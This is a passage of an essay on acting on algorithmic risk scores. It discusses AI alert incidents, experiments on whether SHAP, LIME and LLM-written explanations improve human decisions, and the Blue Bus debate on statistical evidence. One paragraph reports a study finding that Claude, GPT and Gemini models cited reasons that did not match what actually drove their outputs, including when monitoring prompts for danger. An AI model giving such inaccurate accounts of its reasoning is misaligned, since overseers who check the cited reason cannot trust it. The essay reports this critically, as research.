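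A fairer criticism is that she could have looked for a later message before contacting the officer. But she says she tried to reach safety staff, and a rule that sends principals to the central office works only if someone there answers. She may also have meant to ask for something much milder than what happened. The complaint quotes her as texting the officer "thanks for checking" afterwards. The action threshold for having an officer walk over and look is low, and a doubtful picture might well meet it. An armed police response needed far stronger evidence, and nobody seems to have asked for any when the request escalated.

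OpenAI's decision is harder to assess because the public knows about only one account. If reviewers had seen ten like it and one user went on to kill, the threshold for referral was much too high, but if they had seen 50,000, it is far less clear that they should have referred them all. OpenAI has said it would now refer the account, but that doesn't settle the matter because the company knew about the attack when it said so. Hindsight is still only a partial defence. If a dozen employees really did debate calling the police in June 2025, some of them saw the danger at the time.

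Hindsight can also make a machine's mistake look more obvious than it was. Erlanger's auditors already knew which nurse had stolen fentanyl when they went through his records. Honest staff make charting errors too, so many of their records might show the same mismatches. To find out whether Sentri7 should have flagged him, the hospital could apply the auditors' standard to everyone in the surgery center and count how many innocent people it would flag. The software failed badly if the count is two or three, but if it's half the department, investigators would soon have learned to ignore a program that flagged them all.

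A few weeks after the Kenwood incident, another Omnilert alert brought police to a nearby school. Police moved students while they searched the building and found no weapon, according to WMAR-2 News' *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school*. A search can be justified at a probability well below one half, so finding nothing doesn't show that the search was a mistake or that the school system's retraining had failed.

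Each incident also created pressure to prevent a repeat of the same error. In Baltimore County, the Inspector General suggested sending alerts to fewer people, while OpenAI made it easier for staff to refer an account to the police. OpenAI's change should catch some dangerous users whom the old threshold missed, but it will also refer more people who were never going to hurt anyone. To learn whether the benefit outweighs the harm, the company would need to follow up its referrals, including those of harmless users, and a sample of the accounts it decided not to refer.

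## Experiments that add an explanation to the score

A reason for the gun alert would probably not have helped the principal at Kenwood High School, but one incident isn't enough to tell whether explanations help in general, so researchers run experiments. They show people one model's scores for a set of comparable cases, and add the reasons for only some of the people or some of the cases. Since everyone sees the scores, any difference in their decisions should come from the reasons. In most of these experiments, explanations changed how confident people felt or how often they followed the software, but did little to improve their decisions.

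### Lists of factors

The explanation that researchers have tested most is a list of the factors that raised or lowered the score. Suppose an online shop's software gives a payment a 23% probability of fraud, when the average for payments under review is 15%. The list might look like this:

| Factor | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Delivery address differs from billing address | +9 points |
| Account opened two days ago | +7 points |
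| Customer's location matches the card's country | −5 points |
| Low purchase price | −3 points |

The four effects add up to 8 points, the difference between this payment and the average.

SHAP, a popular method for making such lists, calculates each factor's effect by adding the factors in every possible order and averaging the changes in the probability. For example, ignoring the last two factors, the model might give 15% without the first two, 20% with the address alone, 18% with the new account alone, and 31% with both. The address adds 5 points if it comes first and 13 if it comes second, so the average, 9, is its SHAP value. The new account adds 3 or 11 points, so its value is 7. The list therefore doesn't show that the two together are much more suspicious than either alone.

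Other methods calculate this differently. LIME runs thousands of slightly altered copies of the case through the model and fits a simple formula to the results. TreeInterpreter, which works only on models built from decision trees, adds up the changes in the estimate at each fork on the case's path. The choice of method matters because Jesus, Bento and colleagues found in *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021) that SHAP and TreeInterpreter picked the same factors only about half the time.

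Whatever the method, the list describes how the software calculated the score and doesn't show what caused the event. Thieves often send goods to an address other than the cardholder's, but so do people buying presents. A thief who used the cardholder's address would get a lower score, but the payment would still be fraudulent.

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*, recall a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia. It gave unreasonably low scores to patients with asthma, because hospitals routinely gave them more intensive care and the model had no information about that care. A list of factors would have accurately shown that asthma lowered the model's score, but a doctor who took this as a fact about the disease might have sent home someone who needed treatment. A doctor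 who knew how hospitals treat asthma could have seen from the same list that the score was too low, which is a good argument for showing the list.

### Fraud analysts in 2021

Jesus and colleagues, most of whom worked for the fraud-detection company Feedzai, tested whether these lists helped professionals do their jobs. They recruited three experienced analysts to review 1,300 real payments to an online retailer from November 2019. The retailer's software handles clear cases automatically and sends analysts the doubtful ones, so the experiment used only doubtful cases. The researchers picked the payments so that half were fraudulent.

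The analysts reviewed payments in three stages. For the first 200, they saw only each payment's details and history. For the next 200, they also saw the model's score. For the last 900, they saw the score and the six factors that affected it most, shown in red if they raised the score and green if they lowered it. SHAP, LIME and TreeInterpreter were each used to identify the factors for 300 of these payments.

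| What the analysts saw | Correct decisions | Frauds caught | Honest payments declined | Seconds per payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details only | 62% | 36% | 16% | 60 |
| Details and score | 51% | 25% | 20% | 45 |
| Score and SHAP list | 60% | 31% | 12% | 46 |
| Score and LIME list | 59% | 27% | 10% | 50 |
| Score and TreeInterpreter list | 57% | 26% | 13% | 43 |

The score made the analysts faster but reduced their accuracy from 62% to 51%, barely better than chance. The lists seemed to recover much of the lost accuracy, but none of the improvements over the bare score was statistically significant, and no list did as well as the details alone. The drop itself is uncertain, since its p-value of 0.08 is significant only under the lenient threshold of 0.10 that the researchers chose.

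Half the payments in the experiment were fraudulent, compared with about 15% in the real queue, which probably explains much of the poor accuracy. Analysts are right to approve most payments in the real queue, but they still approved about three quarters or more in the experiment, which was bound to produce many errors. The score couldn't help them much either, since only payments with scores in a narrow middle band reach the queue. Everyone also went through the stages in the same order, so practice or boredom could account for some of the differences between them.

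### A repeat at the real fraud rate

Amarasinghe and colleagues, who included several of the same researchers, repeated the experiment with the same retailer and model. Three professional analysts again took part, but the setup was closer to their ordinary work. The fraud rate stayed at 15%. Analysts could escalate a suspicious payment to a senior colleague, as they normally would, instead of having to approve or decline it. Each condition had 500 payments.

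The researchers also added two sham explanations. One listed factors chosen at random from those available to the model. The other listed true but useless facts, such as the last digit of the card number. If real explanations helped only because any list makes people look harder, the sham ones should help too.

They judged the decisions by the revenue the retailer would lose, as a share of what it would have earned if every decision had been right. They estimated that approving a fraudulent payment costs three times its amount, because the retailer loses the goods, pays a surcharge and attracts more thieves. They put the cost of declining an honest payment at 0.8 times its amount, mainly because the customer may not try again with another card. By the action-threshold formula, an analyst should therefore decline a payment when the probability of fraud is above 0.8 / (3 + 0.8), or about 21%.

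| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost | Correct decisions | Frauds caught | Escalated | Seconds per payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details only | 9.5% | 77% | 49% | 5.9% | 79 |
| Details and score | 8.9% | 82% | 49% | 2.2% | 51 |
| Score and SHAP list | 9.7% | 82% | 38% | 3.2% | 67 |
| Score and TreeInterpreter list | 10.0% | 81% | 41% | 2.8% | 66 |
| Score and LIME list | 11.6% | 83% | 39% | 2.6% | 58 |
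| Score and random list | 9.0% | 83% | 39% | 1.2% | 56 |
| Score and irrelevant list | 9.7% | 81% | 30% | 1.6% | 62 |

This time the score saved 28 seconds per payment and raised accuracy, though the fall in lost revenue was too small to be statistically significant. The researchers counted each escalation as a correct decision with a ten-minute delay. About 22 of the 28 seconds came from fewer escalations, so the analysts' own reviews became only slightly quicker.

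Adding real explanations used up some of this saved time. None of the lists, real or sham, differed significantly from the bare score in lost revenue or accuracy. The analysts rated the information in the sham lists far lower than that in the real ones and felt less sure of their decisions when using them, but they performed about as well with either.

The real lists mainly made the analysts feel more confident. They said they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the bare score and 36% with LIME's lists. Analysts using LIME's lists also had the highest accuracy in the experiment, but they lost the most revenue. The differences in revenue could be due to chance, but they illustrate how accuracy can mislead. Someone who approved every payment would be right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts in any condition, but by the researchers' figures would lose about 13% of revenue if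 all the payments were the same size.

The second study's conclusions about explanations are more sceptical, partly because the score alone did not reduce accuracy at the real fraud rate. In the first study, in 2021, the score alone seemed to reduce accuracy, so the lists could look useful by undoing part of that harm. The first study also had no sham lists, so even a significant gain would not have shown that the content of the explanations mattered.

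Three analysts are still very few. About 75 of the 500 payments in each condition were fraudulent, so the drop in frauds caught from 49% to around 39% amounts to seven or eight payments. A moderate benefit or harm could have gone undetected. The analysts also saw SHAP's lists first and the sham lists last, and by then they may have learned to skip the lists. Unlike at work, they got no feedback on their mistakes, so they had little chance to learn what the lists were useful for.

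### Predicting who will reoffend

*Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?* (Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai, 2023) studied many more people but no professionals. The participants were 559 online workers, who estimated on a scale from 0 to 10 how likely defendants were to commit another crime before trial. Each participant judged 30 defendants from real records. One group saw only the defendant's profile, a second saw the profile and a model's score, and four other groups saw the profile, the score and an explanation.

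Two of the explanations were lists of factors, one complete and one showing only the strongest factor in each direction. The other two were counterfactual explanations, which describe changes that would have produced a different result. For example, if the model rated a 23-year-old with four convictions as high risk, the screen might show an otherwise similar person, aged 45 with one conviction, whom the model would rate as low risk. One version could vary any of the six facts the model used, and the other could vary only three of them.

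The researchers measured how much each display closed the accuracy gap between unaided people and the model. The bare score closed 56% of the gap, the complete list 54%, and the other explanations between 38% and 47%. No explanation did significantly better than the bare score, and people in every group were less accurate than the model alone.

When the model's score was wrong, people who saw the more varied counterfactuals made better predictions than people who saw only the score. But anyone who gives a score less weight will do better when it is wrong, and usually worse when it is right. Since this group closed only 45% of the gap overall, its members may have followed the score less without learning to recognise its errors. Their better predictions would show that they recognised errors only if they did not do correspondingly worse when the score was right.

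Participants' comments suggest why the lists might help some people. One kept forgetting to consider a defendant's age until the explanation mentioned it. Another complained that the counterfactuals described "how the algorithm could have decided differently but not why", and several dismissed the counterfactuals because the imaginary defendants were too unlike the real one.

### Written reasons for rejecting a proposal

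Language models can give their reasons in ordinary prose, which is easier to read than a list of numbers and may be more persuasive. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, tested such reasons on 228 people (72 experts and 156 community volunteers) who screened proposals for MIT Solve, a programme that funds projects with a social purpose. They decided which of 48 real proposals from a 2024 competition on health equity met a minimum standard for the next round.

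GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, recommended passing or failing each proposal. Screeners saw no recommendation, a recommendation alone, or a recommendation with written reasons, depending on the condition. The recommendations did not include a probability, so the experiment is better evidence about written reasons in general than about probability alerts.

With either kind of help, screeners were 9 percentage points more likely to fail a proposal. Written reasons made no difference when the model rejected a proposal on objective grounds, which screeners could check against the application. When it rejected one on subjective grounds, which were matters of opinion and harder to check, screeners followed the model 12 percentage points more often if it gave reasons. Experts were no more resistant than the others.

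This version of the paper didn't settle whether the extra agreement was good. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes a newer version that compares the screeners' decisions with those of an independent expert panel. Recommendations improved the decisions only when they came without written reasons. Screeners who read the reasons were especially likely to follow a recommendation to reject, so they turned down more proposals that the panel thought should advance. According to the newer version, the reasons had this effect by "substituting persuasive text for independent verification".

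The researchers who studied Allegheny's wrong scores had similarly worried that staff who could see the model's inputs might stop opening the family's file. The screening experiment supports that worry when the explanation is persuasive prose. A plain list of inputs might not have the same effect, because it contains less argument and more that people can check.

The size of the effect is unclear. *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, by the technology firm Okoone, reports that people agreed with the model roughly 75% of the time with or without written reasons, compared with 54% among people who never saw its recommendations. If those second-hand figures are right, the reasons hardly changed how often people agreed overall, and mainly affected which recommendations they accepted.

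How much harm the extra rejections do depends on the task. If a weak proposal passes the first screening, someone has to read it again, but a good proposal that is rejected is lost. Screeners should therefore need strong grounds to reject anything, yet the written reasons led them to reject more. Extra rejections might do less harm in the fraud analysts' work, because they lose more by approving a theft than by declining a sale.

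In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) similarly report that people relied somewhat more on the model's predictions when they came with written explanations than when they were shown alone, with no substantial change in accuracy.

Written reasons also may not match what determined a language model's answer, since the model produces them in the same way as any other text. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) tested eight models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, comparing the three factors each model cited with the measured influence of those factors on its output. The models usually cited the most influential factors when they recommended advisers, but when they monitored prompts for danger, the kind of risk they cited most often was not the one with the strongest influence. Someone who checks the cited reason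 and finds it sound may therefore not have checked what determined the model's answer.

### How a score changes what people aim for

These experiments test whether people reach more accurate conclusions. A score might also change how high the risk must be before people act.

Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, tested whether seeing a risk score changes how much weight people give to risk. Their 2,140 online participants decided either whether to release defendants before trial or whether to grant government loans for home improvements. The scores came without explanations. The researchers analyzed participants' estimates of risk separately from the decisions they made at a given level of estimated risk. If people who have seen a score refuse more applicants than others who consider the risk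 equally high, the score has changed the weight they give to risk, in addition to any effect on their estimates.

In the loan decisions, the score made people more averse to risk at every level of perceived risk, which reduced the aid they granted by 8.3%. In effect, it lowered the probability of default at which they refused. Someone who thinks a default is four times as bad as turning away a good applicant should refuse when that probability reaches 20%. If the display makes a default seem six times as bad, she will refuse at 14%, even though the applicant and the budget haven't changed.

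In release decisions, by contrast, people became more sensitive to increases in perceived risk. Their decisions differed more between safer and more dangerous defendants, but they didn't become more cautious about everyone. This change increased the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%.

In both settings the scores had improved people's predictions, but the change in priorities worked against that benefit. The new priorities weren't necessarily wrong, since participants might have been too relaxed about risk before. Green and Chen object that introducing a score may change a government's policy on loans or detention without anyone having voted for the change. A study that measured only the accuracy of predictions would not detect such a change.

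The participants were laypeople whose decisions didn't affect real defendants or public money, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to officials. Green and Chen cite a related experiment in which 340 judges made simulated sentencing decisions. Seeing a risk assessment made the judges more likely to imprison a poor defendant and less likely to imprison a better-off one, but the experiment couldn't separate a change in their estimates from a change in their priorities.

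### Choosing not to see the reason

An explanation can also cover things a bare score leaves out, such as whether the software discriminates. Alex Chan of Harvard Business School tested whether people want to know this. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026; Harvard working paper, 2025), participants acted as loan officers and had an AI's predictions of who would default. The loans were real $10,000 loans from a private American lender. Each participant decided whether the lender should approve two loans or only one, according to the trial's registration, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (Chan, 2025). Some participants earned more if the borrowers repaid, while others' pay didn't depend on repayment.

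Rand (2026), in *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough*, reports that participants often chose not to learn why an AI had flagged one borrower as riskier than another. When an explanation revealed that the AI had marked down women or borrowers who weren't white, participants were more likely to override its recommendation, even though following it would have made the most profit. People whose bonuses depended on repayment seem to have anticipated this, since they asked for the predictions but avoided the explanations.

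Participants' avoidance of the explanations faded when Chan described them as purely financial or hid the borrowers' demographic details, so they weren't just trying to save themselves some reading. This fits wilful ignorance, which means avoiding information because it would make a profitable choice harder to justify. A score without an explanation lets someone take the profit without learning how the software arrived at its advice.

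Given this result, an employer that puts the reasons behind a button can't conclude that staff who rarely press it don't need explanations, because the bonus scheme might give them a motive not to look. A bank that wants its loan officers to notice discrimination would do better to show the reasons by default, and to have someone whose pay doesn't depend on repayment examine the model as a whole.

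However, seeing a suspicious reason doesn't guarantee a better decision. In an experiment described in *When Should Humans Override AI?*, from the McCombs School of Business, an AI classified people as teachers or professors from their biographies, and participants decided whether to override it. They did so 4.5 percentage points more often when the explanation highlighted words such as "he" and "she" than when it highlighted words about the job. These overrides were no more accurate than the others. Maria De-Arteaga, who also worked on the Allegheny study, says the explanations made decisions neither better nor fairer.

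Participants apparently treated the gendered words as a sign of bias in each case. But a model that relies on gender may be unfair overall and still be right about a given person. A model can also discriminate without using gendered words, by using other words that correlate with them. The list of factors behind one person's score is therefore a poor way to detect discrimination. Comparing the model's errors across groups is better, but that is an auditor's job and can't be done while someone is deciding a case.

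In a secondary experiment, Chan found another reason why people may neglect explanations. Participants undervalued them even when the explanations complemented what they already knew and would have made their decisions more accurate. To judge an explanation's value before seeing it, a person has to imagine what it might reveal and what she would do in each case. The doctor on the surgical ward would have to think, "If the model has used this blood pressure, I should order the scan, and if it hasn't, I can leave him asleep." People apparently find this reasoning difficult, so how much they say they want an explanation poorly predicts how useful it would be.

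### Whether weak experiments hide the benefits

Work from 2025 and 2026 has made the earlier results more specific without overturning them. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a paradox in which explanations improve decisions only in some cases. Digital Health Insights reports on an August 2026 study in *Nature Medicine* in which adding explanations written by a language model to the AI's prediction did not significantly improve physicians' diagnoses, but did bring their confidence closer to their actual accuracy.

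An experiment that counts only right answers wouldn't measure this benefit. A doctor who can tell when she is likely to be wrong knows when to ask for another test or a second opinion. This may partly vindicate the clinicians who say they want reasons for a sepsis alert. But more confidence helps only if it rises in cases where the person is likely to be right. The fraud analysts also became more confident, but their decisions didn't improve, and they didn't escalate fewer payments.

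Many of the tests were arguably badly suited to finding a benefit from explanations. The fraud experiments used only payments the model was unsure about, so a typical explanation probably listed reasons both for and against suspicion. Amarasinghe and colleagues accept that such lists might be more useful for very high or very low scores. Most of the studies that Hullman and colleagues reviewed also gave participants too little information to find the best choice, so they could have missed the benefit of a good explanation.

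Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, add that the design of an experiment can change how people respond to a score. In a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge saw risk scores only for even-numbered cases. A judge who wants to treat all defendants alike might ignore a score she gets for only half of them, so the trial would underestimate the score's effect if she always had it. People may also respond less after seeing too many warnings or errors. Raji and Liu support this with a mathematical model and a simulation based on the Dane County data, so the size of the effect in practice is unknown. The possibility is still a problem for the case-by-case randomisation that Ben-Michael and colleagues recommend.

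Poorly designed experiments can also make explanations look more helpful than they are. Many early studies asked people to guess what a model would predict, or to say how much they trusted it. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) compared these measures with how well people made an actual decision. According to Amarasinghe and colleagues, neither measure predicted whether an explanation would help people do the real task. The fraud analysts, too, gave higher ratings to lists that didn't help them. Better experiments could therefore lower the estimated benefit of explanations as well as raise it.

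The most serious weakness is that participants in some of these experiments had almost nothing to combine with the score. In the pretrial study, they saw the six facts the model had used, plus the defendant's race and gender. An explanation could remind them of a fact or show them how the model had weighed it, but they had no information of their own, such as the surgical doctor's new blood-pressure reading. Chan's secondary experiment did give participants private information, and the explanations improved accuracy even though participants undervalued them. This is only one experiment, but it agrees with the arithmetic of counting evidence twice, and it is probably the best guide to where explanations are worth showing.

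Explanations may have other uses that these tests don't measure. Developers can use them to find faults before anyone relies on the model, and the person with the high score may have a legal right to one even if it doesn't help the official who decides.

Explanations might also help staff catch errors in the data. In Allegheny, staff could have caught one by seeing the line "earlier reports found: 0". None of the fraud, pretrial or screening experiments planted errors of this kind. In a few cases, researchers could remove part of the record from the model's data but leave the file intact, then show the model's inputs to half the staff. They could count how many errors each group caught, and how often staff who saw the inputs stopped opening the file.

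## The Blue Bus problem: is a bare probability a reason to act?

The experiments on explanations measured whether reasons help people decide correctly, but some decisions may need more than an accurate probability. Many people would object to punishing someone because of a probability alone, even if it were perfectly calibrated and nobody could improve on it. Legal scholars and philosophers have argued for decades about whether that objection is sound, usually using an example about buses.

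A bus runs someone over at night and drives away. The victim couldn't see whose bus it was, but the Blue Bus Company runs 80% of the buses on that road, so the probability that it was theirs is 80%. To win a civil case, she normally has to show only that her claim is more likely true than not. Yet most lawyers think a court shouldn't hold the company liable on this evidence. Now suppose Blue runs only half the buses, and a witness who identifies buses correctly 80% of the time says it was a Blue one. The probability is again 80%, but few people would object to a verdict against the company.

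The witness's 80% reliability gives an 80% probability only because the two companies run equally many buses. The same testimony would give a probability of 41% if Blue ran 15% of the buses, and 94% if Blue ran 80%. The puzzle requires cases with equal final probabilities, so that any difference must come from the kind of evidence.

*Smith v. Rapid Transit*, a 1945 Massachusetts case, inspired the Blue Bus problem. In *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986), the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson points out that the evidence in that case contained no statistics. The defendant had the only franchise for a bus line on the street. *Visualizing Probabilistic Proof* (2015) gives a version closer to the modern puzzle, in which the victim knows the bus was blue and the company runs 80% of the town's blue buses.

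Courts have sometimes accepted such evidence. In 1980 a Michigan appeals court held the rental company Hertz liable for damage caused by a yellow truck with a Hertz logo, because Hertz owned 90% of such trucks. *Causation, Statistical Evidence, and Toxic Torts* points out that courts commonly accept purely statistical evidence in claims about harm from toxic substances. A theory that condemned all statistical evidence would therefore imply that these courts were wrong too.

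### The Wells effect

The psychologist Gary Wells tested the puzzle on mock jurors in 1992. They read about a colour-blind woman who couldn't tell which company's bus had killed her dog. Some learned that the Blue Bus Company accounted for 80% of the bus traffic on the road and the Grey Bus Company for the rest. Others learned that an attendant at a nearby weigh station had recorded a blue bus at about the right time, and that his records were correct 80% of the time. Both groups put the probability that Blue was responsible at 80% on average. But only 8.2% of the jurors given the traffic figures held Blue liable, compared with 67.1% of those given the attendant's record.

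This gap between probability and verdict is called the Wells effect. It differs from ignoring base rates, because the jurors with the traffic figures understood them and gave the right probability, but didn't think it was enough for a verdict against the bus company.

Wells also tried evidence from tyre tracks. In one version, an official testified that the tracks matched 80% of Blue's buses and 20% of Grey's. In another, he said he believed a Blue bus was responsible, based on a matching technique that was right 80% of the time. Jurors again gave similar probabilities, but tended to find against Blue only when the official stated a conclusion. Wells suggested that people discount evidence that would be true whichever bus was responsible. If a Grey bus killed the dog, the traffic figures are still correct, but the official's belief is false.

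Niedermeier, Kerr and Messé (1999), in *Jurors' Use of Naked Statistical Evidence*, found the effect again but favoured another explanation, that jurors hold back when they can easily imagine the other company being responsible. Tripp (2010), in *The Effects of Low versus High Cognitive Load on Judgments of Probability*, reports that Niedermeier and colleagues also had a computer program give the conclusion. Jurors accepted it as readily as a human witness's, so they weren't simply demanding a human source. In later experiments, Hal Arkes and colleagues found that participants who decided for the company were more likely to agree that it is unfair to blame a company without proof of its involvement, however likely that involvement is.

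The size of the effect is uncertain. English, Denison and Friedman (2022) used the bus case in four experiments in *Expectations of how machines use individuating information and base-rates*. Participants thought a verdict against the company was more likely when the evidence came from a witness than when it came from traffic figures, but the difference was never as large as the one Wells found, even when the experimenters copied his percentages and asked for a yes or no. Most participants were predicting a judge's verdict instead of giving their own, which may partly explain the smaller effect. They also expected a computer judge to convict more readily than a human one.

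If people treat alerts in the same way, their response could depend heavily on the wording. An alert that reads "80% probability of theft" resembles the tyre-track percentages, while "Theft detected", from a system whose detections are right 80% of the time, resembles the official's conclusion. A manager might act much more readily on "Theft detected", although it is no better evidence of a theft.

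### Causal connection

Thomson explains the difference in terms of luck. A jury that convicts on a coin toss acts unjustly even if the defendant happens to be guilty, because it needs grounds that make the truth of its verdict more than luck. Thomson thinks only evidence with a suitable causal connection to the event can provide such grounds, because the connection, if it exists, guarantees that the verdict is true. A cab's red paint can cause a witness to see red, and a drunken party for a company's drivers can cause one of them to crash. But a company's share of the traffic neither causes a particular accident nor results from it.

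A higher probability doesn't remove the problem. In another of Thomson's examples, Tice and Simonson independently shoot at the same man, Tice with 95 pellets and Simonson with five. A single pellet kills him, and nobody can tell whose it was. The probability that Tice killed him is 95%, but Thomson thinks it would be unjust to convict Tice of murder for that reason. She does accept some statistical evidence. If members of one race make up a far smaller share of an employer's workforce than of the local population, an intention to discriminate could explain both that disparity and the employer's refusal to hire a particular applicant. The disparity therefore has the right kind of connection to the refusal.

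But a witness who is right 80% of the time doesn't guarantee anything. Thomson replies that a jury needn't be certain of having a guarantee, only as sure as the standard of proof requires. With the witness, the jury then has an 80% chance of having a guarantee, whereas with the traffic figures it has an 80% chance of being right. It's hard to see why a company that didn't cause the accident should care about the difference, since the risk of a wrong verdict is the same.

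### Sensitivity to the truth

*Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) begins with a lottery. If your ticket has a one-in-a-million chance of winning, you don't know that it has lost until you hear the result. You do know if you read the winning numbers in a newspaper and yours aren't there, even if a possible misprint leaves the same one-in-a-million chance that you won. If your ticket had won, the newspaper would probably have said so, but the odds before the draw would have been the same.

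A belief is sensitive if the person probably wouldn't have held it if it were false. If another company's bus had hit the victim, the witness would probably have said so, but Blue would still run 80% of the buses. So a verdict based on the witness is sensitive, while one based on traffic shares is not. If sensitivity makes a belief better, other things being equal, then the verdict based on the witness is better even though both have the same probability of being right.

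Wells's tyre tracks don't fit this explanation well. Suppose eight of Blue's ten buses and two of Grey's ten have one type of tyre, and the rest have another. If a Grey bus had killed the dog, it would probably have left the other type of track, which would have pointed to Grey. The evidence is therefore sensitive, yet jurors were still reluctant to rely on it. Philosophers also disagree about whether sensitivity is the right property. Michael Pardo argues that the legally important property is safety, which roughly means that the verdict could not easily have been wrong. Enoch and Spectre defend their account against him in *Sensitivity, safety, and the law* (2019).

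Enoch and colleagues raise the most damaging objection themselves. They ask you to choose a criminal justice system for your children to live under. One convicts only on sensitive evidence, while the other sometimes relies on insensitive evidence but convicts fewer innocent people. They call choosing the first a kind of "fetishism", because it would put your children at greater risk for the sake of a philosophical nicety. *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?*, a later paper from the same group, returns to this objection and calls the error "knowledge-fetishism".

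Their own defence of the law relies on incentives instead. Suppose that 98% of the people in a stadium got in without paying and a court will convict anyone there on that figure alone. John, who is standing outside, will be convicted if he goes in, whether or not he buys a ticket, so the law gives him no reason to buy one. A camera at the fence gives him a reason, because its footage depends on what he does. Enoch and colleagues developed this argument from Chris Sanchirico's work on why courts are wary of evidence about a defendant's character. They accept that there is no practical reason to refuse statistical evidence where the incentives don't matter or other considerations outweigh them.

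### Mistakes that need an explanation

Martin Smith, another philosopher, argues that a belief is justified only if we would need an explanation for its being false despite the evidence. He calls this normic support. If the witness says the bus was Blue and she is wrong, there must be some reason, such as poor light, bad eyesight or a lie. If a court relies on Blue's share of the traffic and is wrong, there is nothing to explain. A post on Oxford University Press's blog describes the second kind of mistake this way: "you took a gamble and you lost". On this view, a less probable belief can be better justified than a more probable one.

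Enoch and colleagues doubt that this makes the puzzle any clearer, since it is hard to say in general which mistakes call for an explanation. They also ask why a court should care. Someone who goes to prison by mistake suffers as much whether the mistake was a statistical accident or the fault of a witness with poor eyesight.

### The conditions for blame

Lara Buchak's *Belief, Credence, and Norms* (2014) argues that blame requires belief. In her example, your phone disappears from a room that held only Jake and Barbara, and you know that men are far more likely than women to steal phones. You may reasonably be fairly confident that Jake took it, but it would be wrong to blame him. You either believe someone did it and blame him according to how bad the act was, or you don't blame him. You don't blame him 80% as much because you are 80% sure. Buchak concludes that a statistic alone can't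 justify blame, because it can justify high confidence without justifying belief. Lewis Ross lists the failure of statistics to support outright belief among the main explanations of these puzzles.

This fits Jake's case better than the bus company's, because a court can make a company pay for an accident without condemning it. It also doesn't explain why belief should require more than a high enough probability. A sceptic could reply that people who refuse to believe the statistic are inconsistent, and that it is no fairer to blame someone on the word of a witness who is just as likely to be wrong.

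### The case for counting only the probability

*Statistical Evidence* (2022) argues that statistics alone should be enough for a verdict, including a criminal conviction. The simplest argument for this view is that courts would make fewer errors. In 100 accidents like the one in the example, a court that always held Blue liable would be wrong 20 times, and a court that never did would be wrong 80 times. If the witness and the traffic figures give the same probability, accepting only one of them looks like a bias, however common it is.

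All 20 errors would fall on the same company, though. *Causality and Association* (2007) describes a similar case, in which one taxi firm runs 75% of the cabs. The British judge Lord Mackay rejected such reasoning largely because the bigger firm would have to pay for every accident, including the quarter it didn't cause. A court could avoid this by making each company pay a share of every victim's losses equal to its share of the traffic. Over time, Blue would pay about as much as its own accidents cost. This solution works only for money, because a court can't divide a prison sentence between two suspects according to how likely each is to be guilty.

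### What kind of evidence a score is

A score seems more personal than a company's share of the traffic because software calculates it from the patient's own readings or the family's records, but that doesn't settle whether it is statistical evidence. Ross notes that the literature doesn't clearly define statistical evidence, and that we could judge a witness statistically too, by how often people like her are mistaken.

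The answer depends on which facts raised the score, and the doctor can't see them in an alert that gives only a probability. Suppose the surgical patient's 14% comes from a racing pulse and a falling blood count. Bleeding causes both, so the score has the causal connection that Thomson wants, and it would probably have been lower if he weren't bleeding. If the 14% comes instead from his age and the type of operation, which would be the same without a bleed, it reflects only how often patients like him bleed. Philosophers would disagree about a score raised by a blood-thinning drug. Thomson could accept it because the drug can cause a bleed, as the drunken party can cause a crash, but others would object that the drug would be in his record whether he bled or not.

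She can't work out which case she has from the system's general error rate. The system on her ward flags only 10% of patients who aren't bleeding, but that is an average over all such patients, many of whom may be young people who had minor operations. It might have flagged an old man after major surgery whether he was bleeding or not, so she can't conclude from the 10% that this patient would probably not have set off an alert without a bleed.

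Scores that predict future events are less like testimony, because an event that hasn't happened can't have left traces in the data. Caseworkers criticised the child-protection scores for leaving out the current case, and those scores would have been the same if the new allegation had been invented.

By Smith's test, even an excellent score resembles the traffic figures. A score of 80% will be wrong one time in five when everything is working properly, so a mistake needs no explanation. Showing the reasons can change this. If the screen shows that the patient's blood count has fallen by a third since noon and he turns out not to be bleeding, the staff will want to know why it fell. An explanation can give the doctor a different kind of evidence without changing the probability. The experiments that scored explanations by accuracy couldn't measure this.

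### Whether a good track record is enough

*Grounds for Trust*, by Juan Durán and Nico Formanek (2018), argues that people can be justified in believing the output of a computer process they can't see into. Durán and Formanek developed their view, computational reliabilism, for scientific simulations. On this view, a result deserves belief if the process behind it produces true results most of the time. They give four grounds for thinking a process is reliable: tests of the program against its design and against reality, checks that its results hold when the assumptions change, its history of successes and failures, and the knowledge of experts. The clinicians who trusted the TREWS sepsis alerts because they had seen them work reasoned in much the same way.

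A probability alert's good track record supports believing the probability it gives, but not believing that the event itself is happening. The surgical doctor may be justified in believing that the probability of a bleed is 14%, but not that the patient is bleeding. Reliabilism can therefore justify her trust in the number while leaving open what she should do about it.

A standard objection to reliabilism is that it doesn't specify which set of cases to measure reliability on. The revised Epic sepsis model was right about flagged patients twice as often in Oregon as in Michigan, and neither figure necessarily applies to a patient with an unusual illness. Past success also can't rule out a new fault. Good results from earlier tests would not have revealed that Allegheny's software was replacing family records with zeros.

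Reliabilism also gives no reason to prefer the witness to the traffic figures, because always naming the Blue Bus Company is right 80% of the time, just as the witness is. A reliabilist can accept this and count only the probability, but that doesn't answer people who think punishment needs more than a good track record. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* (Smart, James and colleagues, 2020) argues that decisions with serious moral consequences need a moral justification that reliability can't provide. Durán himself, in a 2021 paper with Karin Jongsma on medical AI, agrees that reliable results aren't enough to justify a doctor's actions.

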